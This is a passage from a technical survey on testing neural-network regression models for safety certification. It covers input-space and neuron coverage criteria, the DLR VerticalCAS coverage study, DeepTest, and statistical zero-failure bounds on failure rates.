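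At least 100 tests are necessary, because speed and load alone have 100 combinations. With a careful arrangement, 100 are also enough. The engineer draws a 10 × 10 square with speed bins as rows and load bins as columns, and writes one temperature bin and one pressure bin in each field. Every temperature bin must appear once in each row and column, and so must every pressure bin. Every temperature bin must also meet every pressure bin exactly once. (Leonhard Euler suspected in the 18th century that no such square of size ten existed. Mathematicians found one in 1959.)

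Covering all triples of bins takes 1,000 tests. If the bins are numbered 0 to 9, the engineer runs every combination of speed, load and temperature bins, and uses the last digit of the sum of their numbers as the pressure bin.

| Goal for the torque estimator | Combinations | Fewest tests | Bench time | Share of cells reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bin of each input | 40 | 10 | 30 minutes | 0.1% |
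| Every pair of bins | 600 | 100 | 5 hours | 1% |
| Every triple of bins | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2 days | 10% |
| Every cell | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 weeks | 100% |

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, apply pair coverage to driving data. They describe each image by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface, which gives 72 possible combinations and 57 pairs of values from different categories. Six photographs of a motorway near Munich cover 6 of the 72 combinations and 32 of the 57 pairs. Their program suggests a seventh image, taken on a cloudy night in the inner lane of a dry right-hand bend, which would add seven pairs. The user can exclude impossible pairs such as sunshine at night. With 40 categories of two values each, covering all combinations would take about a trillion images, whereas the number needed to cover all pairs grows at most with the square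 of the number of categories.

Using fewer tests relies on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures come from interactions between only a few factors. A test set that covers all pairs does not control which values of the other factors accompany each pair. In the invented comparison of two torque networks, network A was off by 40 Nm only when full load, severe cold and high altitude occurred together. If each of these is the outermost bin of one input, the 100-test plan contains exactly one test with full load and severe cold. That test could fall in any of the ten pressure bins. Unless the engineer deliberately places it at high altitude, the chance that it lands there is about one in ten, so network A could easily pass all 100 tests.

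The choice of factors also affects which combinations are tested. *M³-Test* (2026), on systems that answer questions about images, notes that a tester can treat each altered image as one factor or split it into the type of alteration and its strength. Splitting allows smaller test sets, but they cover only the lower-order interactions. For the torque estimator, the engineer could instead merge temperature and pressure into a single "climate" factor with 100 values. Covering all pairs of load and climate would then take at least 1,000 tests, including one at full load in severe cold at high altitude.

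A test set built to cover pairs also cannot give the exceedance rate in use unless the engineer weights its results by the operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) criticises combinatorial test sets for this reason.

### The DLR study of VerticalCAS

EASA expects applicants to show that their test data cover the whole operational design domain, but engineers have no standard method for this. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a method based on counting cells. They try it on VerticalCAS, a simplified collision avoidance system that recommends climbs and descents.

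Their method begins with *parameter grouping*, which merges variables that describe similar conditions. For example, the type and intensity of rain or snow could become a single precipitation variable. Grouping can hide differences that matter for safety, so they advise checking it with a sensitivity analysis or by temporarily splitting the group again. VerticalCAS has only five variables, and they grouped none of them.

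In the next step, *dependency analysis*, engineers look for relations between the variables. Some follow exactly from physics. Others, such as the relation between season and temperature, are statistical, and engineers estimate them from data. A statistical relation makes some combinations of values unlikely but doesn't rule them out. A car engine rarely runs at 6,000 revolutions per minute with its coolant at −30 °C, but it can if the driver floors the accelerator right after a cold start. Stefani and colleagues would leave out such combinations only if the certification authority agrees.

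*Constraints* then remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. For VerticalCAS, the DLR team used two. One concerns the altitude difference h between the two aircraft and the time τ until they are closest. The intruder flies level in these scenarios and the aircraft's own vertical rate is at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. A near collision means coming within 100 feet vertically, so the largest relevant altitude difference is

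h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet, with τ in seconds.

With ten seconds left, an intruder more than about 633 feet above or below can no longer become dangerous. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range of 1,500 feet remains relevant. The other constraint removes encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, for instance when the intruder is above and the other aircraft is descending.

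The *bin size* of each variable should depend on its criticality, with finer bins for variables that affect safety more. Stefani and colleagues say that criticality may vary even within one variable. For example, advice that leaves the pilot time to react is worth more than advice given a fraction of a second before a collision, which suggests finer bins at longer times to collision. For the demonstration, however, they assumed constant criticality and used equal bins. The altitude bins are 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

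| Variable | Range | Bins initially | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

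The initial bins give 55,296,000 cells. The team used a single bin for the intruder's vertical rate, because it was fixed in their scenarios, and another for the previous advice, because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This left 192,000 cells, which the physical constraints then reduced by 60.2%, to 76,416.

Finally, *coverage testing* computes the share of the remaining cells that contain at least one recorded state. The method accepts only a ratio of 1, meaning that every cell is occupied. The DLR team used 1.97 million recorded states from their earlier work:

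| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Occupied cells | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

Nearly two million states reached less than 3% of the relevant cells. If they had been scattered uniformly at random over the 192,000 cells, fewer than ten cells would have stayed empty. There was therefore more than enough data, but the states were concentrated in a small part of the domain. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage because the original scenarios were not designed to fill the domain. The percentage fell after the constraints were applied because they removed more than two thirds of the occupied cells.

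The program also lists the 74,415 missing combinations. This list is probably the most useful result, since it shows where to test next. Engineers can turn the missing combinations into new scenarios, run them and repeat the analysis until no gaps remain. Filling the gaps should take far fewer than 74,415 simulations, because one encounter can pass through up to 60 one-second bins on its way to the closest approach. The DLR team has not yet done this and describes the study as a proof of concept.

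Stefani and colleagues say that their constraints remove no combination that matters for safety. Their claim is convincing for the altitude limit, which follows from how fast the aircraft can climb or descend, but less convincing for aircraft that are moving apart. Suppose the aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and slowly descending, with 30 seconds left. If the network wrongly recommends a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft can reach the intruder's altitude in about ten seconds. The situation is harmless only if the network gives sensible advice, which the tests are supposed to check. A cautious team would keep these cells in the analysis.

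### Whether one passing test represents its cell

Counting a cell as covered after one test is useful for safety only if the result indicates how large the error is in the rest of the cell. It does when the error changes little within the cell. If the error changes more, the network can pass a test in every cell and still have large errors between the tested points.

Suppose the torque network's error exceeds the tolerance only between 2,200 and 2,300 revolutions per minute, where the real engine has a resonance that the network does not reproduce. This range lies within the speed bin from 1,840 to 2,360. An engineer who tests the centre of every cell tests that bin only at 2,100. All 10,000 tests pass and coverage is 100%, even though the fault is present in 1,000 cells.

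Placing each test at a random position within its cell helps in this case. The test in each of the 1,000 affected cells then has a 19% chance of revealing the fault, so about 190 tests fail. But if the fault also spans only a fifth of one bin in load, temperature and pressure, it sits inside a single cell and fills about 1/650 of it. One random test in that cell will almost certainly miss it.

The engineer can calculate how smooth the error would have to be. If a test shows an error of 3 Nm and the tolerance is 10 Nm, the error may grow by at most 7 Nm across the cell. Along the speed axis, this allows a slope of at most 7/520, or about 0.013 Nm per revolution per minute. A resonance that adds 30 Nm within 50 revolutions per minute is more than 40 times as steep. A count of occupied cells does not measure this slope, so engineers need a mathematical bound to rule out such peaks.

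Smaller cells reduce the problem but take longer to test. Halving every bin width gives the torque estimator 160,000 cells, which would take about 11 months to measure at one test per cell. Ideally, testers would keep dividing the cells until the failure rate is likely to be the same everywhere within each one, which Wiesbrock calls a "uniformity hypothesis". To apply this rule strictly, they would have to know where the failures are, which is what they are testing to find out. Wiesbrock concedes that refining the cells systematically in this way is hardly possible with realistic resources. He recommends making the model as fine as is practical, since even a rough approximation of real use is better than none.

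The difference between points and cells also appears in the collision avoidance tables. According to Julian and Kochenderfer, the VerticalCAS table uses the value of the nearest grid point, so its scores stay constant around each point. The scores of the network that replaces it can change anywhere between grid points. The grid-point check by Christensen and colleagues cannot detect such changes, but earlier work they describe used proof tools to certify agreement over whole boxes.

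Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety", because an occupied cell shows that someone tested the region but not that the network behaves correctly there. They compare it with a model from conventional software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if the program executes the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches an output that the tester can see. Occupying a cell corresponds only to the first of these conditions.

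The DLR method counts a cell as covered even if the network's output there was wrong, because the formula contains no outputs. Engineers should therefore report the largest error in each cell next to the coverage figure. An empty cell also doesn't prove that the network is inaccurate there. Asudeh and colleagues describe poor coverage as a risk, because a model can still do well in a region with little data if the system behaves similarly elsewhere.

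### Who chooses the variables

All these measures start from a list of variables that someone has chosen. Asudeh and colleagues let the data scientist choose the "attributes of interest" and calculate coverage only for those. In the DLR study, reducing the two variables to a single bin each cut the number of cells by a factor of 288, whereas the physical constraints cut it by a factor of about 2.5. The choice of variables therefore affected the amount of testing required far more than the physical constraints did.

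Each of the nine VerticalCAS networks handles one possible previous advice. The DLR simplification leaves this variable out, so a cell counts as covered even if the recorded states in it used only one of the nine networks. Keeping all nine values would raise the number of relevant cells to 687,744. Coverage would then lie between 0.29% and the reported 2.62%, depending on how many of the values the data contain for each occupied cell. The simplification also fixes the intruder's vertical rate, which limits the result to intruders in level flight.

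The limits set for each variable also matter. Julian and Kochenderfer's table includes altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and vertical rates of up to 6,000 feet per minute, far beyond the DLR ranges. Stefani and colleagues say they took their values from earlier scenarios and wanted to demonstrate the process more than the numbers. In a real project, however, full coverage of the smaller DLR domain would give no evidence about an intruder 3,000 feet above the aircraft.

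A variable can also be missing from the network's inputs. Suppose the car's torque depends on the type of fuel, which is not one of the network's four inputs, and all the measurements used summer fuel. If the data occupy every cell, coverage is 100%. With fuel type as a fifth input with two values, the same data would cover only 50%.

More data cannot fully compensate for a missing input. Suppose that at one operating point the engine delivers 150 Nm with summer fuel and 125 Nm with winter fuel. The network receives the same four inputs in both cases, so it has to give the same output. For at least one of the fuels, that output is wrong by at least 12.5 Nm, half the difference, which exceeds a tolerance of 10 Nm. The developer has to add an input that identifies the fuel or restrict the operating domain to one fuel.

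Repeating the same operating points on different days, with different engines and fuels, can reveal missing variables. If the measured torque varies by more than the sensor's uncertainty, something that affects it is probably missing from the list. This only works for conditions that differ between repetitions, and a team that never considered fuel may well use the same tank every time.

No calculation on the existing data can show that the list is complete. According to MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), an objective estimate of completeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena the data should represent. The document is the final report of a research project for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The consortium tested many methods on several kinds of data and found none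 sufficient alone. It calls a consistent, absolute assessment of completeness an open challenge and recommends involving experts who know the intended use.

For the car, these would include engine developers, test drivers and mechanics who have seen engines fail. Their list will probably be longer than the data scientist's, and each variable they add lowers the coverage figure. The MLEAP Consortium also mentions narrowing the operating domain to what the data represent. If the manufacturer has measurements only for summer fuel, it can approve the torque estimator for that fuel alone, but then the car must detect when the driver fills up with a different fuel.

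## Experiments on coverage criteria computed inside the network

Software researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the network by recording how its neurons respond to each test. They took the idea from *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute.

Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The program performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can execute every line, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, which counts neurons instead of lines. Dozens of variants have followed, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on testing with such criteria.

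### The criteria on a network of six neurons

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains its criteria on a small classifier with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. Replacing the class outputs with a single weighted sum of the second hidden layer's neurons turns it into a regression network. Suppose x₁ is engine speed and x₂ is load, both rescaled to between −1 and 1. The table gives each neuron's formula and its output for three inputs (x₁, x₂).

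| Neuron | Formula | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | max(0, 4x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A2 | max(0, −2x₂) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A3 | max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | max(0, 2A1 − 7A2 + A3) | 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B2 | max(0, 3A1 + 6A2 − 5A3) | 0 | 12 | 1.2 |
| B3 | max(0, −A1 + 4A2 + 9A3) | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A test activates a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a threshold, and *neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. With a threshold of zero, the input (0, 1) activates A1, A3, B1 and B3, and (0, −1) activates A2, B2 and B3, so these two tests reach 100% coverage. Both use the same engine speed, so they don't show how the error changes with speed.

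The result also depends on the threshold. Testers often first rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. B1's output of 3 then becomes 0.375, because the largest output in its layer is B3's, at 8. With a threshold of 0.5, B1 no longer counts as active, and coverage falls to 83%.

*Multi-section coverage* divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If the training data fill the whole domain, A1's output ranges from 0 to 5. With k = 4, its outputs in the two tests, 1 and 0, both fall in the lowest section. Across all six neurons, the two tests reach 10 of the 24 sections. Each test reaches only one section per neuron, so full coverage takes at least k tests.

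*Neuron boundary coverage* counts the neurons whose outputs leave their training range. For example, a speed of 1.2 at full load raises A1 to 5.8. A first-layer neuron can leave its range only for inputs outside the convex hull of the training data, because a weighted sum takes its highest and lowest values over the hull at data points. A test with such an input either exposes a gap in the training data or lies outside the operating domain, where the network is not guaranteed to work.

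The sign-change criteria follow *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which aviation guidance uses for the most critical software. Suppose a program cuts the fuel if the engine is running and either the torque is too high or the torque sensor is faulty. MC/DC requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the decision on its own. For the torque condition, two tests can keep the engine running and the sensor healthy and differ only in whether the torque is too high. Four tests are enough to cover all three conditions.

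Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their *sign-sign coverage* counts a condition neuron A1 and its decision neuron B1 as covered by two tests if A1 and B1 each switch on or off between the tests and no other neuron in A1's layer switches. Three related criteria replace one or both switches with a change in value of a size the developer chooses.

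In their example, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover this pair. A2 also rises from exactly 0 to 2. Their definition doesn't count this as a switch, but it turns B1 off by adding −14 to B1's sum. If only A1 had changed, B1's sum would have dropped to 0, which their definition still counts as on. Covering a pair therefore doesn't prove that one neuron caused the change in the other.

*Surprise adequacy* measures how much the neurons' outputs for an input differ from their outputs on the training data. A simple version is the distance to the nearest training example, calculated from the outputs of all six neurons. If the developer had trained the network only on (0, 1) and (0, −1), this distance would be 4.3 for the input (0, 0.5) and about 10 for (1, −1), which is therefore more surprising. *Surprise coverage* divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets and counts how many contain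 a test.

Learned dynamic models need criteria that take their internal state into account. In *Deep Cruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) record the states of a recurrent network during training, reduce them to a few dimensions and divide the resulting space into cells. *State coverage* is the share of cells visited in training that the tests also visit. *Transition coverage* is the equivalent share for steps from one cell to the next.

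A single neuron illustrates the difference between state coverage and transition coverage. Let its state be s(t) = 0.5 s(t−1) + u(t), where the pedal position u lies between 0 and 1. The state stays between 0 and 2, which we divide into four cells of width 0.5. From each cell, the next step can lead to three cells, so there are 12 possible transitions. If the driver starts at s = 0, presses the pedal fully for three steps and releases it for three, the state runs through 1, 1.5, 1.75, 0.88, 0.44 and 0.22. This sequence visits all four cells but makes six of the 12 transitions. If the training data included all 12 transitions, state coverage is 100% and transition coverage is 50%.

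*DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) groups similar states into clusters instead of using a fixed grid. Guo and colleagues also describe criteria for networks that control machines, such as the share of neurons that stay active for a given duration.

Most of these criteria work for regression because they use only the neurons' outputs. The exceptions need class labels:

| Criterion | Class labels needed? |
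|---|---|
| Neuron, multi-section and boundary coverage | No |
| Sign-change criteria | No |
| Surprise coverage based on the density of training outputs | No |
| Surprise coverage based on distances within and between classes | Yes |
| Coverage of neurons that respond strongly to one class | Yes |
| State and transition coverage | No |
| Golshanrad and Faghih's criteria that combine states and labels | Yes |

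### Why a few tests can activate every neuron

Sun and colleagues point out that a few inputs from the training data can be enough for 100% neuron coverage. In a network with one hidden layer, this is because each neuron's weighted sum of the inputs is largest at a corner of the domain, if the domain is a product of intervals. So if any operating point activates a neuron, at least one corner does too.

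If the car's torque estimator has one hidden layer, tests at the 16 corners of its domain activate every neuron that any operating point can activate, whether the layer has 20 neurons or 2,000. Neuron coverage, like coverage of the convex hull, can therefore be complete without any tests in the interior.

This guarantee doesn't extend to deeper layers, but a few tests that lie far apart will often be enough there too. If each test activated a random half of 200 neurons, ten tests would leave an average of 0.2 neurons that no test activated. But a smooth network activates almost the same neurons at neighbouring points, so ten tests close together would activate far fewer neurons in total.

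Networks that process images can be harder to cover. *DeepXplore* reports that all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, while the test set for detecting malicious files reached 100%.

### Judging an output without a reference value

A program can generate thousands of inputs to raise coverage, but nobody has measured the correct outputs for them. One solution, used in *DeepXplore*, is to search for inputs on which several networks built for the same task disagree. If the networks share an error, perhaps because they learned from the same data, this method will miss it.

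Another solution is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. For the torque estimator, engineers might require that raising the coolant temperature input by 0.1 °C changes the torque estimate by less than 0.5 Nm. They can check this at a million points without using the test bench.

But a network whose output is 20 Nm too high everywhere would pass all these checks. The rule may also be wrong at some points, for instance where a valve switches at a certain temperature. Metamorphic relations are therefore good for finding suspicious outputs, but they can't establish that the error is within the tolerance.

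### DeepTest and the steering angle

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) combined neuron coverage with a metamorphic relation in a program called DeepTest. They tested three regression networks from a public competition for self-driving cars, all of which estimate the steering angle from camera images. Of these, Rambo combines three image networks, Epoch uses one, and Chauffeur passes features from the previous 100 images to a recurrent network. The angles range from −25° to 25°, and the networks rescale them to between −1 and 1.

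DeepTest alters real images, for example by changing the brightness, shifting the picture or adding fog. The correct steering angle should stay almost the same. Tian and colleagues report an error unless

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θ̂ is the labelled angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's output for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The altered image thus borrows its reference value from the original. The factor λ determines how much extra error they accept, and they set it to 5 for their main results.

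Some changes, such as a large rotation, can alter the correct angle. Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors from simple changes only if that type of change, at that strength, shifted the mean squared error by no more than 0.03. They did not apply this filter to rain, fog or combined changes.

To raise coverage, DeepTest combines two image changes at a time and keeps the new image if it activates additional neurons. In Chauffeur's image network, 100 original images activated 46% of the neurons. Applying each change separately, at ten strengths, produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%. The guided search reached 88% with only 254 images. In the largest part of Rambo, the original images had already activated 97% of the neurons, so the search could add little.

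Tian and colleagues then inspected the reported errors by eye and identified 130 false alarms, in which the network's output was actually safe:

| Change to the images | Reported errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 |
| Combined changes from the guided search | 820 | 46 |
| Rain | 741 | 23 |
| Simple changes | 330 | 27 |
| Total | 6,339 | 130 |

False alarms make up about 2% of the total, but 6% for the guided search and 8% for simple changes. Tian and colleagues call the inspection that produced these figures subjective and approximate.

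The number of errors depends heavily on λ. For simple changes, it falls from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. For fog, it falls much less, from 9,018 to 4,448 and 2,801, which means that many of the fog errors were large.

Another drawback of tying the limit to the network's own error is that less accurate networks get a looser limit. Tian and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. If these figures refer to the rescaled angle, λ = 5 allows an error of √0.25 = 0.5 for Rambo, or 12.5°, and about 17.7° for Epoch. The looser limit may partly explain why Epoch had only 393 reported errors, compared with 4,854 for Rambo. A tolerance from a safety analysis would be the same for both networks, and probably much smaller.

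DeepTest shows that altered images can reveal large errors in regression networks without new measurements. Its evidence for neuron coverage is much weaker. Fog images account for 70% of the reported errors, and the coverage search did not select those images. The images it did select account for 13%, but DeepTest does not compare them with an equal number of random combinations of changes. Combining two changes also distorts an image more than a single change, which could cause errors whether or not new neurons become active.

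Tian and colleagues also found that neuron coverage varies with the steering angle. The rank correlation between coverage and the size of the angle was 0.78 for Epoch but about −0.1 for the other two networks. These correlations do not show whether coverage varies with the size of the error.

They also retrained Epoch on the original training data plus a random 66% of the images with artificial rain and fog. On the remaining images, the mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. All these images came from the same recording, so leakage may make the improvement look larger than it would be on a new road.

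### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Du and colleagues experimented on DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text program. They chose 100 recordings that it had transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 variants of them, for example by adding noise or changing the speed. When a variant led to more transcription errors, the network's internal states tended to differ more from those for the original recording. The experiment did not compare test sets of equal size and similar difficulty but different coverage, which researchers would have to do to find out whether coverage itself helps.

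Du and colleagues conclude that raising state coverage should expose more errors. But stronger distortion could explain both the new states and the errors. They also compared individual recordings with their variants, rather than comparing how many faults high-coverage and low-coverage test sets revealed.

Coverage in the experiment also depended strongly on the grid. With 10 intervals in each of three dimensions, 100 recordings covered 26.1% of the cells visited in training, and 12 hours of guided testing raised this to 43.2%. With 100 intervals in each dimension, the same procedure started at 5.5% and reached 28.4%.

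Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage more directly in 2020. They took a standard attack on neural networks, which changes an input in small steps to increase the network's error, and modified it to also favour inputs with higher neuron coverage. According to Golshanrad and Faghih, the study found no positive or strong correlation between neuron coverage and finding more defects. Higher coverage also did not make the inputs more realistic or the outputs more balanced. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, cites this work among several papers suggesting that such criteria may not guide test generation effectively.

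Guo and colleagues link this growing scepticism to a dip in publications in 2021. Researchers then proposed new criteria. Golshanrad and Faghih found that a network's accuracy in the areas their criteria covered differed significantly from its overall accuracy. This suggests that their clusters separate easier inputs from harder ones, but it doesn't establish that a test set with higher coverage would find more faults.

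In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage, which adds up the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs in each layer and so needs no thresholds. In their comparison, it outperformed the older criteria. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) disputes both the criterion and the comparison.

They object that additional tests can lower the coverage value. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring tests that do not raise the value, but then the value depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if the larger ones do. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order reduced coverage by up to 10.42%. The value also has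 no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues' objection to the comparison also applies to many earlier studies. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion should give higher coverage to images designed to fool the network than to ordinary test images. Kim and colleagues reply that finding faults is different from covering behaviour. A test set of only unusual cases may find many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested. If that is right, a high coverage value for such a set does not show that the criterion is good.

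The question is therefore unresolved, and Guo and colleagues still list the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the open challenges. There is even less evidence about regression. The three networks in DeepTest were all for regression, but Du and colleagues tested speech transcription, Golshanrad and Faghih tested classifiers of digits and spoken commands, and Kim and colleagues examined test sets of images for classifiers.

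### Using the criteria to find untested behaviour

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that high coverage means testers have exercised more of the network's behaviour, which lowers the chance of undetected faults. Supporters of these criteria don't claim that high coverage proves a network safe. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, use coverage to guide a search. Their program picks a target that no test has reached, such as an inactive neuron, and constructs an input that reaches it. They say this raises coverage more efficiently than generating inputs at random. Kim and colleagues agree that even Neural Coverage could help guide test generation, apart from the problem that its value can fall.

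Neuron coverage is a reasonable way to find operating regions that the tests missed, especially for networks with thousands of inputs, where testers cannot divide the input space into cells. For a regression network with four inputs, testers can quickly evaluate a million points spread over the domain and list the neurons that activate at some of those points but in none of the bench tests. If a neuron activates only at high load in thin air, and the bench tests never reached that region, the network's output there depends on weights that no test has checked, which is a good reason to take a measurement there.

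The argument that high coverage lowers the chance of undetected faults is less convincing for regression, where the fault is often a feature of the real system that the network failed to learn. If the torque network misses the engine's resonance in a narrow band of speeds, it may have no neuron that responds to the resonance. Nothing then steers a search for new neuron activity toward those speeds. Even if a test falls there, a metamorphic relation may not reveal the error, because the network's output is smooth. Finding the error requires a bench measurement at those speeds.

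Kim and colleagues also mention a criterion that doesn't use the neurons. It compresses images into a small number of features and counts which combinations of those features the tests cover, and it has correlated strongly with fault detection. The torque estimator doesn't need the compression, since its four inputs are already a short list of features. For such a network, testers can cover the combinations of inputs directly and use the neuron criteria to choose additional points.

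## Statistical theory: what passed tests can prove

If testers draw operating points at random from the operational profile and every test passes, they can calculate how high the exceedance rate could still be. The calculation is short and works for any network, but it relies on several assumptions, which regression networks often violate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the network exceeds its tolerance with probability p at a random operating point. One test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a confidence C, such as 95%, and exclude every value of p that would make a clean run this unlikely:

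(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that the exceedance probability is below one in a thousand, testers need 2,995 passed tests. For small p, the formula gives about 3/p tests, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. At three minutes per test, testing the car's torque estimator would take about six days on the bench.

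Testers can also allow one exceedance, but they then need about 4,740 tests to support the same claim. They have to decide this before they start, because otherwise they could respond to any failure by adding tests until the numbers look acceptable.

The 95% means that a network with p = 0.001 would have only a 5% chance of passing all the tests, not that a network which has passed is good with 95% probability. If a developer puts 20 such networks through separate tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, warns that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantees unless developers control it carefully. One way to do so is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates, which for 20 candidates raises the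 number of tests from about 3,000 to about 6,000.

### Zakrzewski's random tests against a simulation

The patent application *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004) uses this bound for networks that replace a known but slow function, such as a fuel tank simulation. A computer can compare the network with the simulation at millions of random points.

His earlier, deterministic method tested the network on a grid. With 20 intervals per input, a grid for five inputs has about 4 million points. At 20 million evaluations per second, testing a grid for ten inputs would take almost ten days, and one for 20 inputs more than 400 billion years. The zero-failure bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so a network with 200 inputs needs the same number of random tests as a network with two.

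Zakrzewski also compares the bound with the more general Chernoff bound, which holds for any number of observed failures. The Chernoff bound requires ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) samples to keep the risk of underestimating the failure probability by more than ε below δ. If no failures are observed, ε replaces ε², so far fewer samples are needed. The times below assume one microsecond per comparison, which Zakrzewski calls optimistic.

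| ε and δ | Samples, general formula | Time | Samples, no failures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 6.9 × 10¹² | 80 days | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 14 seconds |
| One in a billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | Over 300,000 years | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | Under 6 hours |

The required sample size does not grow with the number of inputs, but the result becomes less informative about where errors could be. Suppose the tests exclude an exceedance region larger than one millionth of the domain. With four inputs, a box of that volume spans about 3% of each input's range. With ten inputs, it spans about 25%. A network could therefore fail whenever all ten inputs, such as speed and load, are within a particular quarter of their ranges.

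Zakrzewski draws his points uniformly from the domain but recommends following the operational profile if engineers know it.

### One failure in a billion hours

Requirements for dangerous systems usually limit failures per hour of operation instead of per output. The best-known limit for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend it as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

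If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion per hour therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous testing on one test bench, or 340 years on a thousand.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. They conclude that testing cannot establish failure probabilities this low for life-critical software.

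They also convert the requirement into a failure probability per output, which is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a system that computes ten outputs per second. Slow systems take much less time to test. If a system gives one output a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average testing time before a failure at the permitted rate falls from over a million years to 1.3 years.

Butler and Finelli point out that testers must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than computing it. If a network estimates the remaining life of a bearing once a day, somebody has to run the bearing until it wears out to check those estimates.

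Developers might hope to shorten the tests by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms and extended it. The program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. (That this matches the figure above is a coincidence.)

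Littlewood and Strigini explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and repairing each one helps less. After 40 failures of one command and control system, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Extrapolating from past failures is even harder to justify for neural networks, because retraining can change the output anywhere in the input domain.

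### Prior knowledge, redundancy and other evidence

The zero-failure bound ignores everything engineers know about a network before the test. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

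R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

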